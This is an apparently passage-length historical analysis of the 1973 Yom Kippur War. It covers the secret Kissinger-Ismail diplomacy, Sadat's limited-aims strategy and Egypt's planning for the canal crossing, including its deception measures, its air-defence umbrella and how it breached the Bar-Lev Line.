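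- Egypt might accept recognition of its sovereignty over the Sinai in place of an immediate full evacuation. If Israel conceded the principle, practical arrangements could meet its security needs for a long period.
- Egypt might go first. Syria and Jordan would follow about one stage behind, and Egypt would treat whatever Jordan's King Hussein arranged with the Palestinians of the West Bank as an internal Jordanian matter.

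The reports written at the time are favourable. Scowcroft (1973), Kissinger's deputy, told Nixon that Kissinger found the talks "basically constructive". Kissinger told Nixon on 26 February that he now saw "a glimmer" of how to get a settlement. In a second memorandum, he passed on remarks that Ismail had made afterwards. Ismail was highly pleased with the talks and sorry that he could not be more specific. He agreed that security arrangements might be worked out if Egypt recovered sovereignty, and he was already thinking of another secret trip in April.

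Meir arrived in Washington two days after the talks ended. Kipnis reconstructs her meeting with Kissinger from Israeli records because no American record exists. Kissinger told her the Egyptian approach was new, and she said it was not. He promised to proceed only if they both agreed, and she refused to go along. The next day she allowed him to keep talking to Ismail as long as he did nothing behind Israel's back.

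On 9 March Kissinger described a more detailed plan to Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador. After a peace agreement, the Sinai would be divided into three areas. Egyptian troops would hold the canal sector, Israeli troops would stay at key points, and a demilitarised zone covering most of the peninsula would separate them. This arrangement could last for many years, until relations were fully normal. Before beginning, Kissinger wanted to know whether Israel would drop its demand to annex a large part of the Sinai, which Kipnis puts at about a third. Rabin argued with Meir for two hours, but she rejected the plan completely and later called it "Kissinger's cockroach".

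### The spring of 1973

Sadat, who knew nothing of this exchange, was waiting for Kissinger to name a date for the second meeting, which was repeatedly delayed. In the CIA's *Message to Hafez Ismail*, the Americans said it would be difficult for Kissinger to make a special trip to Europe, but he could meet around 9 May, when he would be there on other business. Kissinger and Ismail met near Paris on 20 May, nearly three months after the first talks. (The Center for Israel Education's *Kissinger and Ismail conduct secret meetings* gives 10 May, which is closer to the date Kissinger first offered.) Kipnis says that neither side had done the preparation needed to reach an agreement, and nothing came of the meeting.

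While he waited, Sadat told Arnaud de Borchgrave of *Newsweek*, in an interview published in the 9 April issue, that Egypt was mobilising in earnest and that a new battle was now inevitable. He added that diplomacy would continue before, during and after the fighting, which fairly summarised his strategy. Few people in Washington took the threat seriously. The Cairo Review quotes Kissinger's later explanation that Sadat "was [always] making terrible threats, which he never implemented".

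Around the same time, Israel received warnings that war would start in May, which led to the Blue-White alert. Kipnis believes Egypt was not really preparing to attack that month and that Sadat wanted to pressure Kissinger. The interview fits this reading, but it would also fit if Sadat had already decided to fight later in the year and saw no harm in trying threats first.

Meir discussed the warnings with Dayan and the minister Yisrael Galili on 18 April, in her inner group, known as the kitchen cabinet. Galili asked whether Israel could prevent a war. He pointed out that it could probably do so by entering talks based on a return to the old border, and he wanted the full government to decide. Dayan advised against putting the question to ministers that way. The three agreed to tell the government that war was possible, but not that negotiations might prevent it.

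### Was a settlement available without war?

Kipnis argues that Israel had a real alternative to war and rejected it with American help. His best evidence is how little Kissinger asked for at the start. Israel only had to stop insisting on a new border deep inside Egypt, and could begin talks without first withdrawing from any territory. Deputy Prime Minister Allon and Rabin thought Israel should negotiate on this basis. In June Dayan changed his mind. He told the Americans, but not his Israeli colleagues, that he could accept Egyptian sovereignty with security arrangements if the talks began after Israel's October elections.

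Meir also had an independent reason to think Sadat was serious. For two years Ashraf Marwan had been reporting that Egypt would recognise Israel and sign a peace agreement, whatever happened on the Palestinian issue. She did not pass this on to Washington, because she thought the Americans would use it to press her to negotiate.

The opposing view is that Ismail was offering Egypt's old terms in friendlier language. According to Kissinger's briefing paper, Sadat would no longer make even a partial agreement without an assurance that he would recover sovereignty over all his territory. Israel would therefore have to concede the border, its main bargaining chip, before it got the Arab recognition, direct negotiations and security guarantees that it wanted first. Ismail offered to end the state of war early but left normal relations until later. He was willing for Egypt to settle first, but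 he said that a settlement with Syria had to follow the same principles, which pointed to the return of the Golan Heights.

Israelis also had a recent reason to distrust such arrangements. Their army left the Sinai in 1957 in return for international assurances about the Strait of Tiran, and Nasser closed the strait ten years later.

Some evidence for this view comes from people Kipnis quotes to support his own. On 6 March Kissinger wrote to Nixon that Ismail's opening positions were no different from Egypt's earlier ones. Kipnis thinks Kissinger was toning down his report because he now knew how strongly Meir objected, which is possible but is an inference about his motives. Galili, who pressed hardest for a discussion, also thought Egypt was offering peace only if Israel withdrew completely to the old line.

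The surviving record of the 9 March plan is also uneven. The American *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973), released by the CIA, records that Kissinger's meeting with Rabin lasted twenty minutes. Kipnis takes the details of the three zones from Rabin's report of a private talk, and that report survives only in the Israeli archives. Rabin had no obvious reason to invent an American plan that his prime minister would hate. But Egypt had not agreed to those zones, and Kissinger may have been describing what he hoped to get from Ismail.

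The Center for Israel Education's *Transcript of Secret Talks Between Egyptian National Security Adviser Hafez Ismail* says that "all informed analyses" reject the idea that American action would have averted the war, but it gives no argument for this. The Center's own *Secret Talks between Egyptian National Security Adviser Hafez Ismail* acknowledges that some scholars think the war was unnecessary.

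A signed peace treaty before October 1973 was very unlikely, because Meir's government wanted to keep land that Sadat would not give up. On 13 May Simcha Dinitz, who had replaced Rabin in Washington, told Kissinger that three-quarters of the Sinai would go back to Egypt. Dinitz thought this was reasonable, but no Egyptian president could have accepted it. Israel could have accepted Egypt's terms, but it refused because it wanted the territory. Several of its most experienced soldiers and ministers were prepared to discuss Egyptian sovereignty over the whole peninsula.

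Serious negotiations might well have postponed the war. According to Kissinger's 6 March memorandum, Ismail said Egypt would not feel it had to set deadlines if there were a serious process. Marwan told Israel that a diplomatic move by Washington, Moscow or Israel itself would stop Sadat from giving the final order. Kipnis adds that attacking during American-led talks would have ruined Sadat's standing with Washington, the government he most needed. But the talks could still have broken down over the border and led to a war in 1974.

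The United States shares the blame for the stalemate. Nixon wrote in February 1973 that he had delayed through two elections and was determined to act. Within days, however, Kissinger gave Israeli Prime Minister Golda Meir a veto, and he then put the matter off until after Israel's election. By spring Nixon was preoccupied with Watergate and did not overrule him.

### What Sadat said afterwards

In his memoirs Sadat wrote that the United States could not act unless Egypt broke the deadlock by force. MAntee, relying on the memoirs, says that Sadat learned from the secret talks not to expect serious negotiations. The records contradict this account of the American position in early 1973. Nixon wanted to act, Kissinger gave Israel a plan and a timetable within two weeks of the first meeting, and Ismail came away pleased. Later that year Kissinger was planning a new initiative for January 1974,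 after Israel had held elections and formed a government.

Sadat may still have believed what he wrote. He did not know about the March plan, Meir's refusal or Dayan's change of mind. He saw only months of postponement, and he could reasonably suspect that Kissinger had arranged the delay with Meir. He was also right that no American proposal would produce an Israeli withdrawal in 1973.

After the war, Sadat gave Kissinger a different explanation. According to the Office of the Historian, Kissinger asked why he had not waited for the initiative the Americans had promised. Sadat said he had wanted to teach Israel that it could not find security in domination, and to restore Egypt's self-respect, something no foreigner could do for it. He also said Egypt could not bargain from a posture of humiliation.

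Kipnis dismisses national honour as a motive invented later, partly because the war might have ended in another defeat. That argument is weak, because defeat could also have ruined the diplomatic plans that Kipnis accepts as Sadat's motive. The two motives are compatible, since Sadat wanted negotiations and expected to do badly in them if he came as the loser of 1967. Even a good American offer might not have removed that concern.

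### Why he did not wait for January 1974

By late summer Sadat had several reasons not to give diplomacy a few more months. He had already waited for an American election and was now expected to wait for an Israeli one. Ismail had told Kissinger in February that Egypt wanted an agreement before Israel voted, so that Israelis could judge it at the polls. The army, whose commanders knew nothing of the secret talks, planned to be ready in the autumn. If Sadat had let the army's planned dates pass, he would have had to explain another failure to act, two years after his "year of decision".

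Events in Israel were also turning against Egypt. On 4 September the "Galili document", a settlement programme for the occupied territories, became public. It planned a group of settlements in north-eastern Sinai and a new city there, Yamit, with a large port. Kipnis says that Sadat saw it as Israel's answer to his peace initiative. Six days before the war, Meir answered Kissinger's renewed call for negotiations by telling him that an election was not a convenient time for serious discussion.

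## What made the war aims limited

Sadat could not retake the Sinai by force, so he chose a limited-aims strategy, which means seizing a small objective, usually by surprise, and then defending it instead of trying to destroy the enemy's army. He needed more than a year to get his own army to accept the idea, and he dismissed a war minister over it.

### Attrition, blitzkrieg and limited aims

The usual starting point for the theory is the work of the American political scientist John Mearsheimer. In Mearsheimer's *Conventional Deterrence* (1985), he disputed the view that deterrence depends largely on which side has more troops and weapons. What matters more, he argues, is which strategy the attacker could use. In a recent video lecture, Mearsheimer's *Origins of the War In Ukraine* (2026), he lists three:

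- Blitzkrieg aims at a quick and decisive victory, like Germany's over France in 1940.
- Attrition also aims at a decisive victory, but a slow one.
- With limited aims, the attacker takes a piece of the other side's territory and goes over to the defensive, leaving most of the enemy's army undefeated.

(Nasser's War of Attrition does not fit the second category well, because he had no plan to defeat Israel's army.)

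Mearsheimer expects a government to attack if it believes a blitzkrieg will work, and to hold back if it foresees a long war of attrition. A limited-aims strategy is easier to carry out than either, but he thinks governments seldom find it attractive because an undefeated enemy goes on fighting. "Limited wars usually turn into unlimited wars," he said in *Conventional Deterrence* (2018), an interview about his book of the same name. He makes an exception when the political pressure to act is so strong that a government takes the risk even without a blitzkrieg option. His two classic cases are Egypt in 1973 and Japan in 1941.

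Japan is an awkward example of limited war because its raid on Pearl Harbor destroyed ships but took no land, though Japan seized much territory elsewhere. Egypt is a much better example, since its weakness in the air ruled out a blitzkrieg and the War of Attrition had discouraged it from another long fight.

The exception for intense political pressure also risks being circular. If the only sign of that pressure is that a state attacked against the odds, the exception can explain any such attack after the event. Egypt showed other signs of pressure before Sadat decided to attack: student riots, lost canal revenue and peace offers that led nowhere.

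### Other attacks it resembles

Egypt's attack fits poorly with the idea of a preventive war, in which a state tries to stop an unfavourable shift in power by crippling its rival's growing strength. Egypt's position was worsening in some ways, as it ran short of money and Israel settled the occupied land. But in purely military terms it had good reason to wait, because its generals wanted years to build a stronger army and better Soviet weapons were on the way. Its plan also left most of Israel's strength intact.

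A state attacks preemptively when it believes its opponent is about to attack, as Elazar proposed to do on the morning of 6 October by bombing Syria first. Sadat did not fear an imminent Israeli attack, and his problem for three years had been that Israel was content to do nothing.

Sadat's attack was closer to a fait accompli, in which one side takes something and leaves the other to choose between fighting for it and accepting the loss. The political scientist Dan Altman argues in *Taking Territory* that this has become the more common form of conquest (summarised in the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman*, 2026). Before 1945 states often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories, but since then they have more often seized small regions and tried to avoid a war.

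Sadat meant to seize a small strip along the east bank of the Suez Canal, but he also needed enough fighting to alarm Washington and Moscow. If Israel had quietly accepted the loss, the stalemate would have continued a few miles further east, with nearly all of the Sinai still behind Israeli lines.

The remaining possibility is a diversionary war, which a government starts to distract its public from trouble at home. Stein and Richard Lebow argue that political weakness drives leaders to attack even when the defender's threats are credible. Lieberman calls this the "weakness thesis" and treats it as a variation on diversionary war theory. He replies that weakness alone does not cause wars, and that leaders attack when weakness coincides with an opportunity.

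Sadat was certainly in trouble at home, where Egyptians were angry about the occupation and the endless mobilisation. The war was an attempt to end both, rather than a diversion. If Sadat had only needed a distraction, he could have resumed the shelling at less risk. He would also have had little use for months of talks with Kissinger that were kept secret from the Egyptian public.

### A small objective and a large goal

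The war was limited in its battlefield objective. In the first phase of the plan, the Egyptian army was to hold bridgeheads ten to fifteen kilometres deep on the east bank of the Suez Canal. The canal is about 160 kilometres long, so even an unbroken strip fifteen kilometres deep would have covered only about 4 per cent of the Sinai. Sadat wanted the whole peninsula back, and officially he also wanted Israel to give up the other Arab territory it had captured in 1967.

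*Anwar Al-Sadat's Grand Strategy in the Yom Kippur War* (Bean and Girard, 2001), a student paper from the US National War College, describes the military theatre as limited and the political theatre as total. Sadat tried to involve almost everyone who might put pressure on Israel. He courted African and non-aligned governments, many of which broke off relations with Israel, and sought help from the oil producers. In July 1972 Heikal, who had been close to Nasser and wrote for the semi-official newspaper *al-Ahram*, argued in print for using oil as a political weapon. According to Gawrych, Sadat raised the subject with King Faisal of Saudi Arabia during a pilgrimage to Mecca in January 1973.

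Superpower intervention was also a possible answer to Mearsheimer's objection that limited wars do not stay limited. Sadat hoped that the United States and the Soviet Union would step in to end the fighting at a good moment for Egypt. Bean and Girard point out that Washington would not allow Israel to be defeated, that Moscow would not allow Egypt to be defeated, and that neither wanted the conflict to escalate until it was drawn in. Détente, which had kept both powers from pressing for a settlement, might therefore make them quick to impose a ceasefire. Sadat's hope was reasonable, but he could not control when they would intervene.

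### Heikal's battle and Sadat's ten centimetres

Mearsheimer also classes Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a limited-aims attack, contrary to what he calls the conventional wisdom in the West. He has to infer Moscow's aims largely from the size of its army and its early offer of talks, whereas Egypt's aims are easier to establish because Egyptians wrote them down.

The earliest outline is an article that Heikal published in *al-Ahram* in 1969, while Nasser was still president. Heikal drew a line between defeating Israel in a war, which he was not proposing, and defeating it in a battle. He imagined Arab forces destroying two or three Israeli divisions, killing 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers and driving the rest from their positions, "even if only a few kilometers back". Gawrych quotes the effects Heikal expected:

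- The myth that the Israeli army was invincible would be gone.
- Israeli civilians would start to doubt that the army could protect them, with unpredictable results.
- Israel could no longer hope to impose peace on the Arabs.
- The United States would change its policy towards the conflict.

Heikal's battle was limited only in territory. He contemplated at least ten times as many Israeli dead as in the 1967 war, and a small country with such losses would have had every reason to retaliate with full force. Still, his plan is recognisably the strategy of 1973, and it appeared four years earlier in a newspaper available to Israeli intelligence.

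Nasser had made no final decision about another war when he died. Sadat made the idea smaller and more practical. On 3 June 1971 he told his commanders to plan an offensive within Egypt's capabilities and "nothing more". He said that crossing the canal and holding even ten centimetres of the Sinai, which he admitted was an exaggeration, would completely change the political situation internationally and among the Arabs.

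Sadat used almost the same image in his memoirs. In a passage quoted at the start of Meek's *The Illusion of Defeat* (2016), a US Army monograph on Egyptian strategy, he recalls telling Nasser that recapturing "even four inches" (ten centimetres) would transform everything. This recollection may be self-serving, but his remark of June 1971 shows that he held the view at least two years before the war.

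According to the memoir, Sadat also wanted a foothold so firm "that no power on earth could dislodge us". Egyptian raiders had crossed the canal before and gone home, but another raid would not have served his purpose, and neither would a bridgehead that Israel wiped out in two days. Egypt needed very little land, but it had to hold that land against an army that specialised in counter-attack.

Bean and Girard complain that Sadat never explained exactly how a small military success would produce a settlement. He does not appear to have worked out why such a success would bring the superpowers close to a confrontation, or why the Americans would then press Israel after years of supporting it. They suspect he had run out of alternatives and put all his hopes in the one course he had not tried. He had ruled out a full offensive because Egypt's army and economy were too weak for it, and more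 shelling along the canal because it had already failed.

The complaint is only partly fair. Heikal had described how a lost battle might change Israeli opinion, and Sadat could point to precedents. In an April 1973 interview with *Newsweek*, he compared Egypt with Vietnam, where he thought the Americans had trusted their computers and ignored the determination of the Vietnamese. His aides told the interviewer that the Vietnamese communists had lost on the battlefield in 1968 and 1972 but still gained a psychological victory. Egypt had lost the 1956 war but got the Sinai back within months.

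Sadat had a plausible theory of how to shock Israel, but his theory of how the shock would move Washington was closer to a guess, and neither Vietnam nor the 1956 Suez crisis supported it very well. In Vietnam the United States was tiring of its own war, whereas Sadat needed it to put pressure on an ally. It had done that in 1956, but President Eisenhower was angry with Israel, Britain and France for attacking Egypt. This time Egypt would be the attacker, using Soviet weapons.

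### The quarrel with the generals

In January 1972, just after his "year of decision" ended, Sadat called his senior commanders to his house in Giza. Most of them wanted a general war for the Sinai, but not soon. Apparently only Shazly and the artillery commander, Said al-Mahi, were willing to risk a limited crossing.

General Muhammad Sadiq, the war minister, opposed a limited war. The army's studies predicted 17,000 Egyptian casualties in crossing the canal, and Soviet calculations ran as high as 35,000 for the first four days. Sadiq saw no political gain from such a bloodbath, even if Egypt ended up holding a bit of the Sinai. He wanted 250,000 better trained and equipped troops who could beat the Israelis in a decisive battle, and he stressed that the air force could not yet challenge Israel's.

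Egypt's assault force in October 1973 had just over 100,000 combat troops, so the lower forecast would have meant losing about one man in six and the higher one about one in three. Both forecasts turned out to be far too high, but Sadiq could not have known that, and he had a strong argument based on the figures available to him. He was also asking much the same question that Bean and Girard asked three decades later, which was how taking a strip of desert would lead to a settlement.

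Gawrych reports that Sadat objected mainly to the delay. The army would need five to ten years to become as strong as Sadiq wanted, but the public would not wait that long and the economy could not sustain a war footing until then. That was a good reason to reject Sadiq's alternative, though it did not show that a limited war would work.

The argument lasted ten months and ended at a stormy session of the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces on 24 October 1972. Sadat then dismissed Sadiq. The deputy war minister and the commanders of the navy and the Cairo military district also lost their posts.

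Mearsheimer said in his 2018 interview that deterrence is likely to hold when political leaders want a war but their generals doubt they can win it. His example is the German generals who kept Hitler from attacking France in the autumn of 1939. For most of 1972, the Egyptian generals' doubts similarly helped deter Egypt from attacking Israel. Sadat removed this obstacle by replacing the generals.

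Sadat replaced Sadiq with Ahmad Ismail Ali, who as head of general intelligence had also judged the armed forces unready for war. Unlike Sadiq, Ismail was willing to carry out a modest plan loyally. His caution suited Sadat, who warned him not to lose the army as Egypt had in 1967. Detailed planning began in November, and by the following summer the army was ready for a limited war.

### The directives of 1 and 5 October 1973

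Sadat put his war aims in writing five days before the attack. The *Directive from President Sadat to the Commander-in-Chief of the Armed Forces* (1973), addressed to Ahmad Ismail and dated 1 October, opens with his grievances. Sadat wrote that Israel had occupied Arab land for more than six years and that, with American help, above all weapons, it was trying to impose a settlement that would give it almost absolute control of the region. He added that Egypt had looked for a solution in every possible way since the ceasefire of June 1967.

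The order, which Gawrych quotes, was to challenge the "Israeli Security Theory", the Egyptian name for Israel's belief that military superiority alone would keep the Arab states from trying to regain territory. Its several parts limit the war to different degrees.

In his directive, Sadat told the army to act "according to the capabilities of the armed forces". This phrase limited the war more than any other part of the directive. It repeated his instruction of June 1971 and ruled out the decisive battle that Sadiq had wanted.

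Sadat then asked for "the heaviest losses on the enemy" and set no upper limit. In this respect the directive is as ambitious as Heikal's article. He wanted to convince Israel that continued occupation "exacts a price too high for [it] to pay", and he meant to do so by killing Israeli soldiers, knowing that Israelis were acutely sensitive to such losses.

Finally, Sadat predicted that a successful challenge could make "an honorable solution" possible in the short term, and that over a longer period a series of changes would alter Israel's thinking and morale. No general could plan an operation to bring about these changes in Israeli politics. Sadat gave Ismail no line to reach, no town or pass to capture and no date on which to stop.

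Ismail apparently wanted something firmer. On the eve of the war he asked for a second document, to put on record that the armed forces were going to war for limited objectives in keeping with their means. He presumably wanted protection in case Egyptians later asked why he had stopped so close to the canal. Sadat's *Strategic Directive from President Sadat to the Commander-in-Chief of the Armed Forces* (1973), dated 5 October, contains three missions:

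1. To end the "military deadlock" by breaking the ceasefire on 6 October. The army would accomplish this by opening fire.
2. To inflict the greatest possible losses in men, weapons and equipment. There is still no figure that would count as enough.
3. To work for the liberation of the occupied land in successive stages, as the possibilities open to the armed forces developed.

Ismail had asked for proof that the war was limited, and the third mission only partly provides it. It does not require the army to liberate the Sinai in one campaign, but it allows for a second stage if the first goes well. Commanders could therefore cite it as a reason either to stop after the crossing or to go on.

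Gawrych's main criticism is that the directive did not identify a clear end state, the situation in which the army would have done its job. Sadat expected the crossing to restore Egyptian pride, discredit Israel's theory and let Egypt negotiate from strength, and he left the rest to diplomacy.

A partial defence of Sadat is that he could not have named a place where the army's advance would achieve his purpose, which was to get Washington to take up the conflict seriously. But he could still have set a line for the army to hold until Washington did, and he did not.

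### The road to the passes

The plan, code-named Operation Badr, had two phases. In the first, five infantry divisions would cross the canal and establish their bridgeheads within four or five days. The leadership would then either order an advance, most likely to the strategic passes of Bir Gifgafa, Giddi and Mitla, or wait to see how things developed.

The passes lie fifty to fifty-five kilometres from the canal, so even if the second phase had reached them, Israel would still have held more than four-fifths of the Sinai. But the advance would have changed the character of the war, because Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles covered only about twenty kilometres of the east bank. Beyond that, Egyptian tanks would have been exposed to the Israeli air force.

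Gawrych finds that none of the three men at the top was seriously committed to the second phase, the attack on the passes. Shazly thought it suicidal, and Ahmad Ismail considered it an unnecessary gamble. Sadat believed the bridgeheads would be enough to break the stalemate, and he did not want to risk them before the negotiations. Senior officers below them expected to attack the passes and trained for it. In Gawrych's terms, Sadat wanted a war of *tahrik*, to get politics moving, while many of his officers were preparing for a war of *tahrir*, or liberation.

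The army's deployment supports this reading. Sadat wanted to capture Qantara East quickly because no Arab army had yet retaken a city from Israel, and this ghost town on the east bank had once been the second city of the Sinai. He also wanted to put Ismailia and Suez City out of range of Israeli guns quickly. To meet these demands, Ismail gave extra armour to three of the infantry divisions, and the other two then demanded the same. He ended up assigning 1,020 tanks to the crossing, leaving 330 in the operational reserve and 250 in the strategic reserve. He took the armour for the crossing from the reserves that would have had to drive to the passes, which he would hardly have done if he had seriously intended to attack them.

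In his memoir, *The Crossing of the Suez* (1980), Shazly describes two rival plans from 1971 onwards. Operation 41 aimed at the passes, and the Egyptians drew it up with their Soviet advisers, partly to show Moscow how many weapons they would need. High Minarets, which Shazly favoured, stopped about ten kilometres beyond the canal. Egypt could carry out only the second plan, which became the basis of Operation Badr. According to Shazly, Ismail told him in April 1973 to add an advance to the passes because the Syrians would not go to war for anything less. Shazly writes that the deception disgusted him, but he went along with it on the understanding that the advance would probably never take place.

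Shazly had a motive to say that Sadat cheated an ally, since he had broken with Sadat and was living in exile when the book appeared. Abd al-Ghani el-Gamasy, the army's chief of operations in 1973, maintained in his own memoirs that the passes were a genuine objective and that Egypt should have gone for them sooner. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because if Sadat and Ismail were hiding their doubts from the Syrians, they also had to hide them from most of their own staff.

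### The bargain with Assad

Sadat needed Syria because a war on two fronts would divide the Israeli army, which could otherwise concentrate against one opponent at a time. By April 1973 Assad had agreed to attack with him. But Assad wanted to take back everything Syria had lost, while Sadat wanted a foothold in the Sinai and a negotiation. The Golan Heights covers only 444 square miles, against 23,622 for the Sinai, so the Syrian army could hope to overrun all of it in a single offensive.

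Egyptian and Syrian interests would therefore diverge as soon as Egypt stopped advancing. Syria needed Egypt to keep attacking so that Israel could not turn its aircraft and reserves against the Golan. An Egyptian halt ten kilometres from the canal would free those forces when Syria most needed them occupied. Assad later told his biographer, Patrick Seale, that he had understood that Egypt was committed to reaching the passes. This matches Shazly's account, but both men had reasons to blame Sadat for how the war turned out.

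The last meeting before the war shows how loosely the allies worked together. Ahmad Ismail, the nominal commander of both armies, flew to Damascus on 3 October and found that the Syrians wanted to postpone the attack by a day or two. They also wanted to start at dawn, with the sun in the Israelis' eyes, while the Egyptians preferred 6 p.m., to cross the canal in the dark. Assad kept to 6 October and settled on 2:05 p.m. According to Gawrych, Egypt would have attacked on the 6th with or without Syria.

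Sadat probably never firmly decided whether to advance to the passes. The placing of the tanks and his repeated warnings suggest that he expected to stop near the canal, but the third mission of 5 October suggests that he would have taken more if the Israeli army had collapsed. Leaving the question open was useful before the war because it kept Assad in the alliance and the Egyptian generals at work. It became dangerous once the fighting started, because Sadat had no agreed stopping line to point to when Syria came under heavy attack and appealed for help. On 14 October he sent his tanks towards the passes.

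## How Egypt planned around Israel's military advantages

Egypt could not match Israel's air force or tank crews in the time Sadat was willing to wait, so his planners looked for an attack in which both would matter less. Lieberman calls this "designing around", or finding a form of attack that the defender's strengths, and therefore its deterrent threat, do not cover. He applies the term to both the War of Attrition and the 1973 war, and asks whether deterrence failed in each.

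During Nasser's War of Attrition, shelling across the canal kept Israel's tanks out of the fight but left its aircraft free to bomb Egypt. In 1973 Egypt had to counter Israel's intelligence, air force, armour and canal defences, all on the same afternoon.

### Hiding an attack behind an exercise

In 1967 the Israelis knew Egypt's routines in detail. Heikal later described in *al-Ahram* how their aircraft struck at an hour when Egypt's air defences were exposed. Egypt's commander-in-chief was flying to inspect the Sinai at the time, and his senior field commanders were waiting for him at an airfield.

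The Egyptians could not hide an army beside a canal 200 metres wide, so they disguised the build-up as the army's usual autumn manoeuvres, which it announced well in advance in 1973. Units marched up to the sand rampart on the Egyptian bank to train, then marched away, leaving some of their men hidden behind it. By then the Israelis had seen many false alarms. The historian Michael Doran, in an essay the Hudson Institute published for the war's fiftieth anniversary, counts 22 Egyptian mobilisations in 1972 and 1973, about one a month. Sadat claimed in his memoirs that he caused the alarm of May 1973 on purpose.

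Other measures suggested a government with no war in mind:

- Egyptian intelligence spread stories that Sadat was ill and looked for a house in Europe where he could supposedly have treatment.
- Newspapers announced sailing races in which the commander of the navy would take part.
- The government invited the Romanian defence minister to Cairo for 8 October.
- On 4 October it announced the demobilisation of 20,000 troops, and it gave soldiers leave for the pilgrimage to Mecca.
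- On the morning of the attack, soldiers sat along the canal posing as fishermen.

Very few people knew the date of the attack. Sadat and Assad gave it to their war ministers and chiefs of staff on 22 September. Egypt's two field army commanders were told on 1 October, division commanders on the 3rd, brigade commanders on the 4th, and battalion and company commanders on the 5th. Platoon commanders had six hours' notice.

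Gawrych attributes much of Egypt's success to Israeli overconfidence, and the evidence supports him, though Egyptian accounts credit brilliant planning. *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Penney, 2012) quotes an American post-mortem from December 1973 that described the intelligence before the attack as "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate". Egypt's deception did less to hide the preparations than to explain them away to analysts who already doubted that Egypt would fight.

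The Egyptians were also lucky. On 13 September Israeli pilots shot down twelve Syrian fighters and lost one aircraft, and Israeli commanders afterwards thought Syria's military build-up was preparation for a reprisal. A last-minute compromise with the Syrians over the hour of attack also helped, because the Israelis expected the attack four hours later.

Israel was counting on two days' warning, during which its air force would attack the Arab missile sites while its reserve divisions drove to the front. Egypt's surprise attack caught the garrison off guard and denied Israel that time, which also protected the missiles that the rest of the Egyptian plan depended on.

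### The air-defence umbrella

According to Doran, Sadat's generals told him that Israel would have air superiority, but that surface-to-air missiles could cancel it over a limited area. Egypt already had missiles at the canal. It had moved them there in August 1970, on the night the ceasefire took effect and in breach of its terms. Some Israelis had wanted to bomb them at once, but Nixon opposed this.

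The zone they covered, which reached about twenty kilometres into the Sinai, was Egypt's air-defence umbrella. It combined several Soviet weapons, so that a pilot who evaded one was likely to meet another:

- The SA-2 and SA-3 were heavy missiles at fixed sites, and they provided most of the coverage.
- The SA-6, which was new to the region, travelled on vehicles and could keep up with tanks.
- The SA-7 was small enough for one soldier to carry and fire.
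- The ZSU-23-4 was a vehicle with rapid-firing anti-aircraft guns.

Doran calls this the first example of an "anti-access, area-denial" strategy, the modern term for keeping a stronger force out of a zone instead of defeating it. That slightly overstates its novelty, since Soviet crews had been defending Egypt with missiles since early 1970. Attacking under the cover of such missiles was new, however, and Gawrych also regards a major offensive built on air defence and infantry missiles as an innovation.

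The range of Egypt's surface-to-air missiles largely determined how far the army could go. Moving an SA-2 or SA-3 battery took at least nine hours, and transferring many of them to the east bank of the Suez Canal during the war would have left gaps in the coverage. The Egyptians therefore planned bridgeheads ten to fifteen kilometres deep, which launchers on the west bank could already protect with at least five kilometres to spare. The Sinai passes were more than twice as far away as the missiles could reach.

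This also solved the problem of Egypt's weak air force, which no longer had to win control of the sky. It was to bomb targets in the Sinai at the start of the war and support the crossing. After that it would mostly stay west of the canal as a reserve against Israeli raids and avoid air battles with Israel's fighters.

### Infantry against tanks

After 1967 the Israeli army put its money into tanks and neglected its infantry and artillery. It converted some infantry brigades to armour, left the infantry that travelled with the tanks to mop up behind them, and planned to use aircraft as "flying artillery". This approach had worked in 1967, when tanks with little or no infantry support raced across the Sinai, but it left Israeli tank brigades with few means of their own to deal with enemy soldiers who stayed in their foxholes and fired back.

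Egypt gave those soldiers two main weapons. The Sagger was a guided missile that two men could carry. The operator set up the launcher, took cover nearby and steered the missile all the way to its target with a joystick that sent signals down a thin wire. Gawrych gives its range as one mile and Doran as two. The Sagger was useless at very short range, so other men carried the RPG-7, a shoulder-fired rocket launcher that could hit a tank at up to about 300 metres.

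Israel relied on aircraft in place of artillery, so the missiles that kept its aircraft away also protected the Egyptian infantry from bombardment. One Egyptian brigadier said that Israeli tanks breaking into a deep defence would be "a rich meal for starved men".

The infantry also had support from their own side of the canal, where the Egyptians had spent several years building earth mounds high enough to overlook the Israeli sand wall. Observers took the mounds for lookout posts, according to a CIA study of September 1975. On 6 October tanks and Sagger teams fired over the wall from the mounds, while artillery spotters directed shells at targets up to five kilometres beyond the canal.

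### Breaching the Bar-Lev Line

The Israelis had built their sand rampart at the water's edge, with slopes of 45 to 65 degrees. It was 20 to 25 metres high according to Gawrych, but 12 to 15 according to the CIA study. To open a gap seven metres wide, enough for a tank, the Egyptians would have to move 1,500 cubic metres of sand. Israeli planners thought Egypt would need 24 to 48 hours to break through and establish a sizeable bridgehead.

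Sixty men with explosives and a bulldozer needed five or six hours to open one gap in the Israeli sand wall, if they were not under fire. The Egyptians expected the first Israeli tanks within half an hour and a whole armoured brigade within two hours. At the end of 1971 a young officer suggested washing the sand away with water from the canal. The army bought 300 British pumps, five of which could clear a gap in three hours. In 1972 it bought 150 German pumps, which were more powerful, and two of these with three British ones cut the time to two hours. The Egyptians practised with the hoses in their exercises, but the Israelis apparently did not realise what they were for.

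The Israelis had also laid pipes to pour crude oil onto the canal and set it alight. Some Israeli sources say the system was unreliable and that only a couple of outlets worked, but Egyptian frogmen still blocked the openings with concrete on the night of 5 October.

### A broad front and a second front

Egypt sent five divisions over the canal along almost its whole length, whereas an army crossing a river usually concentrates on one or two points. There was no main attack, and the Israeli command lost hours looking for one. The broad crossing also gave Israeli aircraft more bridges to find and hit, and Egyptian engineers added dummy bridges to mislead them.

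The Syrian attack on the Golan Heights divided Israel's forces further, and the threat of one had already done so before the war. By 6 October Elazar had moved the 7th Armoured Brigade from the Sinai to the Golan. Another brigade flew in to replace it, using tanks already in the Sinai. Once the fighting started, the air force gave priority to the Golan because the Syrians were close to Israeli towns, while the Egyptians would still have had to cross a desert.

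### The crossing

At 2.05 p.m. on 6 October about 250 Egyptian aircraft attacked air bases, missile sites and command posts in the Sinai. Some 2,000 guns opened fire on the Israeli forts. Fifteen minutes later the first 8,000 men set out in rubber boats. They climbed the rampart, went round the forts and set up ambushes about a kilometre inland.

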